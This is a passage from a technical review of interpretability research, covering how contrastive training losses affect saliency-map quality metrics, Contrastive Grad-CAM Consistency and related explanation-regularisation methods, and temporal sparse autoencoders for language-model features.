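- **Complexity** is the size of the highlighted area. The score is the entropy of the map, which is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution.
- **Coherence** is overlap with the object. One score is the share of images in which the most important pixel lies on the object, and another is the share of the attribution that does.

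(The published pixel-flipping formula uses the drop in output, which would make higher scores better. The reported numbers make sense if the researchers used the output itself.)

### Results on ImageNet-S50

These are the average scores for Grad-CAM.

| | Better if | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (pixel-flipping) | lower | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
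| Continuity | higher | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Contrastivity | lower | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Complexity | lower | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Coherence: top pixel on object | higher | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Coherence: share on object | higher | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Classification accuracy (%) | higher | 89.17 | 85.85 | 82.55 |

The first four rows varied by at most 0.01 between seeds, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the gaps.

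The entropies look nearly equal because they are logarithmic. An entropy of 10.20 is equivalent to spreading the attribution evenly over about 54% of the image, and 9.70 to about 33%, so the supervised contrastive maps are considerably more compact.

Continuity and contrastivity use the same measure of similarity, and the supervised contrastive loss raised both scores. A map that never changed would have perfect continuity and the worst possible contrastivity, so some of the gain in stability may come from maps being more alike in general, for instance because compact maps share large blank areas. This is probably not the whole explanation, since similarity under noise rose by 0.23 and similarity between classes by only 0.14. On CIFAR-10, maps for different classes had almost nothing in common, whichever loss was used, and continuity improved only from 0.54 to 0.57.

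The triplet loss's top-pixel score of 0.67 is probably a real decline from 0.84, although Arrighi and colleagues call the coherence results too noisy to interpret. They base this on the large standard deviations, such as 0.37 for the score of 0.84. But each image counts as either a hit or a miss, so a hit rate of 0.84 always gives a standard deviation of 0.37 across images. The uncertainty of the average would be much smaller, about 0.01 with 1,000 test images.

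The results for the other two losses are also inconclusive, but because the two kinds of map disagree. Under supervised contrastive training, the share of attribution on the object rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with Grad-CAM but fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with Eigen-CAM. The study's closing paragraph nevertheless lists coherence among the main improvements.

The triplet loss did no better than cross-entropy on faithfulness or continuity here, although it had improved both on CIFAR-10. A contrastive loss alone is therefore not enough to produce better maps. Any benefit seems to depend on the particular loss and on how well it trains the network.

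### What pixel-flipping measures

The faithfulness scores for both datasets and both kinds of map show a curious pattern.

| Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-S50, Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-S50, Eigen-CAM | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

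Grad-CAM explains a particular class and Eigen-CAM does not, yet their scores in the same network differ by at most 0.03. Changing the training loss changes the scores by up to 0.10. Perhaps both maps highlight the same object. But we would also expect this pattern if the score mostly measured how quickly each network loses confidence when pixels are removed, regardless of which pixels they are.

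One reason to suspect this is that the curve begins at the network's confidence in the intact image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, warn that a change in calibration alone can alter such scores, which makes them unsuitable for comparing different networks. Suppose the cross-entropy network starts with an average confidence of 0.95 and the supervised contrastive network with 0.56. If both lost confidence at the same proportional rate, a score of 0.17 for the first would mean 0.10 for the second, even if their maps were equally good. Such a large gap in starting confidence may be unlikely, but a smaller one could still account for part of the difference in scores, and Arrighi and colleagues do not report the starting values. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this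 problem by comparing only detections that start at a similar strength.

Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also react differently to damaged images. An image with many missing pixels looks unlike ordinary training data, so the output may change because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. Other research has found that contrastive networks are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, so their predictions on damaged images may be more reliable. If so, Arrighi and colleagues write, pixel-flipping may measure faithfulness more accurately in contrastive networks, and the cross-entropy maps are not necessarily less faithful.

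The direction of this effect is hard to predict. A network that quickly loses confidence when an image looks odd will get a low score with almost any map, while one that copes well with damage will stay confident for longer and score higher. Khosla and colleagues found that supervised contrastive training made a ResNet-50 slightly more robust to corrupted images, which would push scores in the opposite direction from Arrighi and colleagues' result.

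Removing pixels in random order would help to separate the map's effect on the score from the network's. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) provides this baseline for networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. A small vision transformer scored 0.22 with its map and 0.48 with random pixels, so its map was clearly informative. A DenseNet scored 0.54 with its map and 0.51 with random pixels, so its map was no better than chance. Arrighi and colleagues did not report a random baseline. If random removal also gave the supervised contrastive network a score 0.07 lower than the cross-entropy network's, the difference would not be evidence of a more faithful map.

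### Differences in training

The compared networks had the same architecture and data, but their training differed in several other ways.

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions, ImageNet-S50 | crops, flips | crops, flips, strong colour changes, greyscale, blur |
| Optimiser, ImageNet-S50 | AdamW | RAdam |
| Epochs, ImageNet-S50 | 160 | 160 |
| Distortions, CIFAR-10 | small shifts, flips | larger crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale |
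| Epochs, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 |
| Batch size, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 256 |
| Final classifier | trained with the encoder | trained afterwards for 100 epochs |

The training distortions are probably the most serious problem, especially for continuity. The continuity test adds noise of about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Training with blur and colour changes teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, so it could make the maps steadier whichever loss is used. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust networks generally have steadier and more plausible-looking maps, but that these maps are not necessarily more faithful.

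The difference in epochs affects only CIFAR-10, so it cannot explain the results on ImageNet-S50. The triplet networks are also a partial control, because on ImageNet-S50 they had the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the supervised contrastive networks. Those settings alone evidently do not improve the maps. We cannot say the same about the distortions, because Arrighi and colleagues do not specify which ones they used with the triplet loss.

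The supervised contrastive network was also 3.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-S50, which could be a reason its maps scored better. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have less correct attribution maps, for example when they made a ResNet deeper. They compared architectures, so their finding may not apply to two losses on one architecture. The supervised contrastive loss does not always lower accuracy. Khosla and colleagues reached 96.0% on CIFAR-10 with it and 95.0% with cross-entropy, whereas Arrighi and colleagues got 94.8% and 95.3%.

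Arrighi and colleagues trained the two final classifiers with different optimisers, which could make the Grad-CAM maps differ for a reason unrelated to the contrastive loss. They used AdamW for the cross-entropy network on ImageNet-S50 and plain gradient descent for the classifier on the supervised contrastive encoder. With plain gradient descent, the updates that cross-entropy gives to the different classes' weights cancel out, so any part that all classes share stays near its starting value. AdamW rescales each update separately, so they no longer cancel. The shared part can change a Grad-CAM map without changing any prediction.

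Gairola and colleagues found that how this last layer was trained mattered much more than how the encoder was trained. They replaced cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises adding the same amount to every score. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the grid score rose from 50% to 80% for MoCo-v2 and from 52% to 92% for DINO. No method of training the encoder, contrastive or supervised, consistently gave the best maps. However, binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve Grad-CAM on ordinary ResNets, the combination Arrighi and colleagues used. The Eigen-CAM maps, which do not depend on the classifier, also became more compact and stable with supervised contrastive training, although the gain in stability on ImageNet-S50 was small.

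### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of the loss, one would train cross-entropy and supervised contrastive networks, each with weak and with strong distortions. All four would need the same number of epochs and equally careful tuning. Khosla and colleagues have shown that this is practical. Using the same family of distortions for both losses, they reached 78.7% on ImageNet with the contrastive loss and 77.6% with their own cross-entropy network. If strong distortions alone made the cross-entropy maps as stable as the contrastive ones, the contrastive loss would not be responsible for the gain in stability.

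After training, the researchers would freeze every encoder, including the cross-entropy ones, and train the same kind of classifier on each, preferably with binary cross-entropy. They could also leave out the classifier and use Lin and colleagues' method to explain each image's similarity to the same set of reference images. It would also help to compare networks at equal accuracy, which they could do by saving each network at several points during training.

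Measuring faithfulness would require a score that can be compared between networks. Hesse and colleagues propose one that divides the image into 16 patches, deletes one patch at a time and records how far the class score drops. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution the map gives to each patch. Because only the ranking matters, a network gains no advantage from being more confident overall.

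Their method first fine-tunes each network on images with a missing patch, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a contrastive encoder with a classification loss would reduce the difference under study, so here it would be better to include such images in the original training of all four networks.

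## Classifiers trained with an added contrastive term on explanations or concepts

Arrighi and colleagues changed the loss on a network's features and then examined how its saliency maps changed. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) instead trains the maps directly, by adding a contrastive loss that compares them to the ordinary classification loss. The saliency maps then fall much more on the objects that people have marked. The evidence that the network also classifies for better reasons is weak, because most of the improvement disappears when a different method produces the maps. Related methods apply contrastive terms to the words in a text, to learned concepts and to groups of features.

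### A heatmap that moves with the image

If we shift a photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "dog" should shift with it, but in ordinary networks it often does not. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, wanted to correct this through training. They could not simply train the network on correct heatmaps, because a network might recognise a dog by its face, its fur or its tail, and each would be a valid explanation. They therefore required only consistency. For each image, their method has four steps:

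1. Compute the heatmap for the class that the network predicts, using Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's channels by their effect on the class score.
2. Crop, rescale or flip the image at random, and transform the heatmap in the same way.
3. Compute a new heatmap from the transformed image, for the same class.
4. Treat the heatmaps from steps 2 and 3 as a positive pair, and the heatmaps of the other transformed images in the batch as negatives.

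The loss is InfoNCE applied to heatmaps:

loss = −log ( exp(s₊/τ) / sum over all images in the batch of exp(s/τ) )

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity of the positive pair, and each s compares the heatmap from step 2 with the new heatmap of one image in the batch, including the image itself. The temperature τ is 0.5. The total loss is cross-entropy plus λ times this term. The term uses the predicted class, so it also works on unlabelled images.

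Suppose a heatmap has four cells in a row and the dog is at the far left, so the heatmap is (1, 0, 0, 0). After the image is flipped, the heatmap should be (0, 0, 0, 1). The batch contains one other image, with the heatmap (0, 1, 0, 0).

| New heatmap of the flipped photograph | Similarity to the flipped original | Similarity of the other image's heatmap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the dog: (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
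| Stays in place: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All heatmaps are uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

The last row shows why the loss needs negatives. A uniform heatmap is consistent under any flip or crop, so a network could minimise a loss that compared only the positive pair by always producing uniform heatmaps.

### Agreement with annotations, and its cost

Pillai and colleagues measured the share of each heatmap that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. These are the results on ImageNet.

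| | ResNet-18: accuracy (%) | ResNet-18: share in box (%) | ResNet-50: accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: share in box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 69.8 | 54.5 | 76.1 | 54.8 |
| With CGC | 66.4 | 65.8 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Consistency without negatives | 67.0 | 44.1 | 74.8 | 39.8 |

The last row tests the contrast more directly than most of the earlier experiments, which compared one contrastive network with another. Removing the negatives made the heatmaps spread across the whole image, and the score fell below that of the ordinary network. The version without negatives also used squared distance instead of InfoNCE, but one would expect the collapse from the four-cell example. Pillai and colleagues did not try other ways to prevent it, such as penalising heatmaps that spread too widely, which might work equally well.

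The heatmaps also became more consistent on new images, where ResNet-50's CGC loss fell from 3.15 to 2.64. In batches of 32 images, uniform heatmaps would give a loss of 3.47. We can calculate that no network could get below 1.65, so consistency was still far from perfect.

Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 3.4 for ResNet-18. With ResNet-18, a λ of only 0.01 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while the share in the box rose by just 1.7. It is odd that such a weak term would account for most of the drop in accuracy, so the networks may have differed in some other aspect of training. At λ = 2, the share in the box was lower than without CGC. Training a ResNet-50 took about 100 hours instead of 70.

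The gain carried over to unfamiliar scenes. On UnRel, a set of photographs of unusual combinations such as a person riding a giraffe, the share in the box rose from 51.7% to 74.2%, but accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%.

Accuracy rose instead when the task was to distinguish similar classes. Pillai and colleagues fine-tuned networks to recognise 200 species of bird and 196 models of car, using either few or all of the labelled images. Each cell gives the result without CGC, then with it.

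| | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, accuracy (%) | 13.7 → 15.8 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 66.4 → 68.4 | 80.1 → 81.5 |
| Birds, share in box (%) | 55.5 → 61.6 | 57.6 → 63.6 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 63.7 → 71.1 |
| Cars, accuracy (%) | 6.1 → 6.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 61.1 → 63.0 | 89.7 → 90.3 |
| Cars, share in box (%) | 60.5 → 60.5 | 64.1 → 62.1 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 65.6 → 69.0 |

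The paper's text gives the gain on birds as 4 points with five and ten images per class, but its results show 3.5 and 2.0 points. On aircraft and flowers, the gains with few labels were between 0.2 and 1.5 points. When only 1% of ImageNet's training images had labels and the rest were used only for the consistency term, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.2%.

With five images per class, the car network became more accurate while its heatmaps moved slightly off the cars, so the extra accuracy does not seem to require better-placed heatmaps. Pillai and colleagues suggest that inaccurate networks produce noisy heatmaps, but the bird network trained on one image per class was much less accurate and its heatmaps still improved.

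### Better reasons or tidier maps?

CGC adjusts the whole network, so a heatmap can improve because the network relies on different evidence or because Grad-CAM shows the same evidence differently. Pillai and colleagues explicitly assume that Grad-CAM is accurate. Even if that holds for an ordinary network, it may not hold for one trained to produce particular Grad-CAM maps.

Training can change a ResNet's Grad-CAM maps without changing its predictions, because a weight that all classes share affects only the maps. If training removes such a weight from a grass channel, the grass disappears from the dog's heatmap and a larger share of the heatmap falls inside the box, but the network's predictions depend on the same features as before.

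The share of the heatmap inside the box can also rise because the heatmap shrinks. A tiny spot anywhere on the dog scores 100%. The negatives encourage small spots, since heatmaps that completely cover two centred dogs will overlap, while a spot on one dog's ear need not overlap a spot on another's paw. In one example, the ordinary network's heatmap covered a whole red-headed woodpecker, and the CGC network's covered only the head. Pillai and colleagues consider this an improvement because the head distinguishes the species. It may well be, but a spot on the tail would have raised the score just as much.

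A second explanation method gives a better indication of whether the network's evidence changed. Pillai and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with contrastive top-down attention, which passes the class score back through the network and was not part of the training. The share in the box rose from 74.8% to 75.5%. They present this as a sign that the improvement generalises, but the gain is only 0.7 points, compared with 17 for Grad-CAM. We would expect a larger change if the network now relied much more on the object. The ordinary network may already have relied mostly on the object, and Grad-CAM may have shown this poorly.

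Their only faithfulness test was insertion, which restores an image's most important pixels first and tracks the prediction. With CGC, the area under the curve, where higher is better, rose from 0.486 to 0.522. This is modest evidence in favour of CGC, but as with pixel-flipping, the difference may come from the networks rather than the maps. The test is also sensitive to its set-up. *LICO* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.535 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same accuracy, which is 0.049 above the CGC paper's baseline and so a larger difference than CGC's gain of 0.036.

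A more basic limit of consistency is that a network can give consistent explanations while relying on a bad reason. Suppose the horse photographs in a training set all carry a photographer's mark, and the network recognises horses by the mark. When we shift the photograph, the mark and the heatmap shift with it, so the loss is low.

Conversely, a heatmap that looks wrong to people may be faithful. Pillai and colleagues list a photograph labelled "dogsled" as a failure. The ordinary network's heatmap covered the sled, while the CGC network's covered a dog. Dogs are good evidence for a dogsled, so the second heatmap could accurately show how the CGC network classifies the image. One could test this by removing the dog and checking whether the prediction changes.

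### Experiments with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested under controlled conditions whether better maps mean better reasons. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that predicted the label during training. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

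Some networks were trained with a penalty on the explanation that either discouraged attribution outside the clothing or pushed the attribution map to match the clothing's outline. These penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but affected the maps less. The copies worked well when the shortcut was a square or a background, which can be cut out of the image, and less well when it was a tint.

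Better behaviour did not guarantee faithful maps either. In one case, a combination of these methods made a network more accurate when its shortcut, a coloured square, was absent. The network also relied more on the clothing, and its maps were more likely to highlight it. Yet the maps were less faithful than before in a test that perturbed the images. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had. The original maps were faithful because they highlighted the square that the network was using.

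Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found a similar separation in text classifiers. They trained the attention weights in a network's top layer to match the words people considered relevant. Agreement with people, where 100 is perfect, rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for those weights. For five other attribution methods, the largest change was from 59.0 to 64.5, and most scores hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss, because the network could keep its old computations in lower layers.

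When they instead required close agreement for a method that combines attention across all layers, the other methods' agreement rose too, in one case from 59.0 to 87.9. This suggests that training on explanations can change what a network bases its predictions on if the explanation covers enough of the network. But the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 91.1. Grad-CAM in CGC depends on a single layer, and the small gain with a second explanation method resembles the pattern in the first experiment.

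Neither study used a contrastive term, and both trained networks with information about which parts of the input should matter, which CGC does not use. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examines CGC in a brain-scan classifier whose training loss does not use tumour outlines. It argues that better localisation should not be taken as greater faithfulness, and it treats consistency under transformation as a third, separate property. It illustrates consistency only with example images, so it does not establish how well the loss achieved consistency, its immediate aim.

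### Successors and a failed replication

LICO, by Lei and colleagues, compares images with text rather than heatmaps with each other. It aligns an image network's features with CLIP's text encodings of the classes. On ImageNet, they reported that LICO raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 53.5 to 57.1 and accuracy from 76.1% to 76.3%. The paper also compares LICO with CGC, but its accuracy figures for CGC match the original ones almost exactly, so this is probably not an independent replication of CGC.

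In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) mostly could not reproduce the LICO results. Accuracy fell slightly on all four datasets, and most of the faithfulness scores got worse. On ImageNet, the insertion score for Grad-CAM dropped from 32.6 to 24.7. The replication was not exact, because they used only a fifth of ImageNet's images and had to write parts of the training code themselves. Their results are still a reason for caution about small gains from a single research group.

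Other successors also use consistency. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) weights training images according to how much their heatmaps change under an adversarial attack. Paid raters judged the resulting heatmaps, but raters can only judge whether a heatmap looks sensible, not whether it matches the network's computation. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses consistency under geometric transformations and explicitly aims to change the evidence the network relies on. Shortcut tests like those of Dembinsky and colleagues would be a suitable way to check whether it does.

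### Contrasting the important words with the rest

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022) added a contrastive loss to text classifiers in *Improve Interpretability of Neural Networks via Sparse Contrastive Coding*. A small extra layer gives each word a score between 0 and 1. In "the plot is dull from start to finish", it might select "dull" as the foreground and the other words as the background. One loss trains the network to classify the sentence from its foreground, and another keeps the foreground short. The contrastive loss pulls a sentence towards its own foreground and towards sentences with the same label, and pushes it away from backgrounds and from sentences with other labels.

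The main test keeps only the four highest-scoring words and counts how often the prediction stays the same. On film reviews, it stayed the same 74.0% of the time without the contrastive loss and 85.8% with it. The backgrounds contributed little, since leaving them out of the contrast still gave 84.5%. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 94.0% to 94.2%. The contrastive loss clearly improves the four-word test score, but it also trains the network to represent a sentence and its foreground alike, which is close to what the test measures.

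Liu and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting the five most important words and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. On film reviews, the drop for BERT, a language model, was 30.0 percentage points with ordinary training and 32.9 with their method. They ranked the words with LIME, a separate explanation method, so the test does not show whether the new layer's own scores are faithful.

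This method probably changes what the network relies on, because it trains the network on the foreground alone, much like the most effective method in the shortcut experiments. But the researchers specified the foreground in those experiments, whereas the network learns it in this method. If a director's name predicts good reviews in the training data, the name may become part of the foreground, and training could then strengthen the network's reliance on it.

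### Concepts that hold across domains

A network trained on photographs may represent a clip-art alarm clock differently from a real one. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) trains a network to activate the same concepts for both. The network describes each image by a set of learned concepts, gives each concept a relevance score and combines the concepts and scores into a prediction. A contrastive loss pulls together the concepts of distorted versions of one image and pushes them away from those of other images. A separate penalty pulls the concepts of each class towards a prototype averaged over both domains, here photographs and clip art.

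Adding the contrastive loss helped the network adapt to new domains. It raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.4% for the move from computer-generated objects to real photographs, and from 56.1% to 60.2% for the move from photographs of office objects to clip art.

The contrastive loss measurably improved accuracy but had a negligible effect on the concepts themselves. Sinha and colleagues measured "fidelity", defined as the overlap between the concepts of two images from the same class, not faithfulness to the network's computation. The contrastive loss changed this score by at most 0.02 in any of 11 comparisons. The prototype penalty and its companion terms had already raised it, in one case from 0.42 to 0.59. Some of the concepts look meaningful, such as one that responds to round faces, including those of alarm clocks and rotary telephones, but the evidence for this consists of selected images.

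### Invariant, variant and free features

Shen, Tu and Shi (2025), in *Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations*, assign roles to features in advance. Invariant features should stay the same when a recording is shifted in time or a sensor is rotated, variant features should change, and free features have no constraint. The contrastive loss is

loss = d_inv / ( (1 + β × d_var) × d_neg )

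where d_inv and d_var are the cosine distances between the invariant and variant features of two versions of one recording, and d_neg is the distance between the invariant features of different recordings. If d_inv = 0.1, d_var = 0.5, d_neg = 0.8 and β = 1, the loss is 0.1/(1.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.083. Moving the variant features further apart lowers it. However, if d_inv reaches 0, the loss is 0 whatever the variant features do, so perfect invariance removes the reason for them to record the change.

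For heart recordings, the similarity between a recording and a time-shifted copy rose from 0.25 to 0.91. Shen and colleagues treated all 256 features as invariant in this experiment, so the result shows that training for invariance works but does not test the division into groups.

The motion experiment does test it. The task was to recognise six activities from a phone's accelerometer at any orientation. Accuracy was 84.0% with rotated training data alone, 84.9% with invariant and free features, and 86.7% with invariant and variant features. In another test with rotated sensors, accuracy was 87.7% with 32 invariant features out of 128 and 87.1% with none, although the published loss is undefined in the latter case. The benefit therefore seems to depend little on having both invariant and variant features.

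Shen and colleagues call the result a "glass box", but their evidence is accuracy, robustness and plots in which the activities form clearer clusters. The loss uses cosine distances within each group of features, so rotating the features inside a group does not change it, and single features need not mean anything. The meaning of each group as a whole is also untested. If the variant features encode the sensor's orientation, a simple classifier should be able to predict the angle of rotation from them, but not from the invariant features.

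## Temporal sparse autoencoders: a contrastive term for language-model features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a trained language model. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a contrastive term that encourages some of the autoencoder's features to stay similar from one word to the next. These features carry more information about a text's topic. However, an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features showed no improvement, and researchers who repeated the training got mixed results.

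### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation, which also reflects the text before that token. In Gemma 2-2b, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Single numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

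activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the non-negative strength of one feature. Training minimises the squared distance between the two sides. A rule called BatchTopK keeps only the largest f values in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Bhalla and colleagues used about 16,000 features, of which about 20 were active for a typical token. For the token "plants", the active features might include "biology" and "plural noun".

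Sparsity and non-negativity already tie the features to particular axes, so a sparse autoencoder does not need a contrastive term for that. It may still find uninteresting features.

### Features for single words

Bhalla and colleagues complain that many features only track particular tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. They list 58 features for the word "the" in one public dictionary of more than 32,000 features. They blame the training, which treats each token separately even though a topic usually lasts for many tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in time*, similarly argue that standard sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are independent across time.

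The language model does seem to retain information that the features don't show. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a standard feature becomes active, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a while. The alignment lasts longer in real documents than in text made by joining sentences from different documents.

The share of features that count as single-token depends on the definition. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature only if one complete word made up at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activated it most, and the second-strongest activation was at least 30% below the strongest. Only 1.48% of features qualified in GPT-2 Small and 0.47% in Gemma 2-2b.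 With looser thresholds and word fragments allowed, the figure for GPT-2 Small rose to 29.2%. As published, the strict definition would exclude a feature that responds equally strongly to every "the", so it probably undercounts single-token features.

### Pulling neighbouring tokens together

A temporal sparse autoencoder designates 20% of its features as high-level. Its loss has three parts:

loss = error using only high-level features + error using all features + α × contrast

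The first part makes the high-level features reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the other features reconstruct the rest. This arrangement comes from an earlier method, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder.

The new contrastive term is InfoNCE at temperature 1, applied to the high-level features. The positive for each token is the token just before it, and the negatives are the earlier tokens of the other pairs in the batch. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so the negatives come mostly from other texts. The full version adds the same loss with the roles of the two tokens swapped, and α is 1.

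The paper's example sentence is "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." The table assumes that the current token is "convert", the token before it is "plants", and the only other pair in the batch is "judge ruled", from a court report. It shows three ways to use two high-level features. The last column gives the squared distance between "convert" and "plants", a simpler measure of consistency.

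| What the two features record | "convert" | "plants" | "judge" | Contrastive loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, law | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0 |
| Noun, verb | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 2 |
| Nothing: both always 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.69 | 0 |

The contrastive loss is lowest when the features encode the topic. Parts of speech change from word to word, so they fit better among the low-level features, which have no contrastive term. The squared difference cannot separate topic features from features that never change.

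Because the contrastive term uses only cosines, it influences which information goes into the high-level group but not which axes the group uses.

### Topic, context and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal sparse autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2-2b and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160m. They compared these autoencoders with ordinary BatchTopK ones and with Matryoshka ones that had the same 20/80 division. The Matryoshka version is a good control because it differs from the temporal one only in lacking the contrastive term.

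Simple classifiers were used to test what the features contained. Given the features of a token from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the classifiers predicted the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal features did clearly better on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The results were similar for both models and on two other collections of text.

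The subject result is the stronger evidence. Recognising which question a token came from is close to the training task of matching tokens from the same passage. But two questions about European history never form a positive pair, so the network had to learn what they have in common in some other way.

The two groups are only partly separated. Part-of-speech information is spread equally between them. Judging by the feature numbering, the high-level group includes a feature described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which seems to respond to spelling.

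The next table gives the standard measures. Smoothness is based on the largest change in each active feature between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the model's activation, so lower values mean smoother features.

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pythia: smoothness, all features | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia: smoothness, high-level / low-level | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 | – |
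| Pythia: automated interpretability score | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemma: variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemma: smoothness, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma: smoothness, high-level / low-level | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.12 | – |
| Gemma: automated interpretability score | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The high-level features are smoother than those of the Matryoshka autoencoder, but the loss trains for something close to this, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked. The low-level features became less smooth, and the average over all features hardly changed. The contrastive term seems to sort steady and changeable information into different groups of features without making the dictionary smoother overall.

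Even this sorting did not fully replicate. When Luo and colleagues retrained the method on the same two models, the high-level features were again smoother on Gemma (0.10 against 0.15) but less smooth on Pythia (0.18 against 0.11). They were testing a rival method, and they gave the high-level reconstruction error a weight of 0.2 and the full error 0.8, whereas the published formula weights them equally.

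### The automated interpretability score

The last measure in the table uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of human judges. The model first reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "medical case reports". It then uses the explanation to sort a mixture of passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. A feature scores well if the model sorts the passages correctly.

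The temporal autoencoder scored lowest on Pythia and tied with the others on Gemma. The gaps are small compared with the standard deviation of the individual scores (0.15 to 0.17), and Bhalla and colleagues describe both steps as very noisy. However, Luo and colleagues found much the same with a similar test, in which the temporal autoencoder scored 0.87 on Pythia and 0.85 on Gemma, compared with 0.91 and 0.89 for the best baselines.

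The score may favour features that track single tokens, since "the word 'the'" is easy to check in a short passage. Luo and colleagues measured how long each feature in their method tends to last. On Pythia, the shortest-lasting half scored 0.93 and the longest-lasting 1% scored 0.84. On Gemma, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. A flat score could therefore hide some improvement in topic features, but it is no evidence that the contrastive term makes the dictionary easier to explain, and whether the score predicts usefulness is a separate question.

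### Steering a model and examining a dataset

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the features could steer a model when strengthened as it generates text. They steered Gemma with 30 features at nine strengths, and Llama graded whether each text contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The temporal features gave a better combination of the two than features from their Matryoshka autoencoder or the best public one. At a high strength, the temporal feature for medical case reports produced a plausible description of a 42-year-old smoker's chest X-ray, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a string of repeated digits.

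This advantage plausibly arises because steering keeps a feature active throughout a text, which is how the high-level features were trained to behave. But the comparison also depends on which features the researchers chose. Judging by the numbering of the 29 features listed for each method, 22 of the temporal ones came from the first 20% of the dictionary, compared with 15 of the Matryoshka ones. In both methods, the features in that part must together reconstruct the activation without the rest of the dictionary, so they tend to be more general. A fairer test would use the same number of features from this part of each dictionary.

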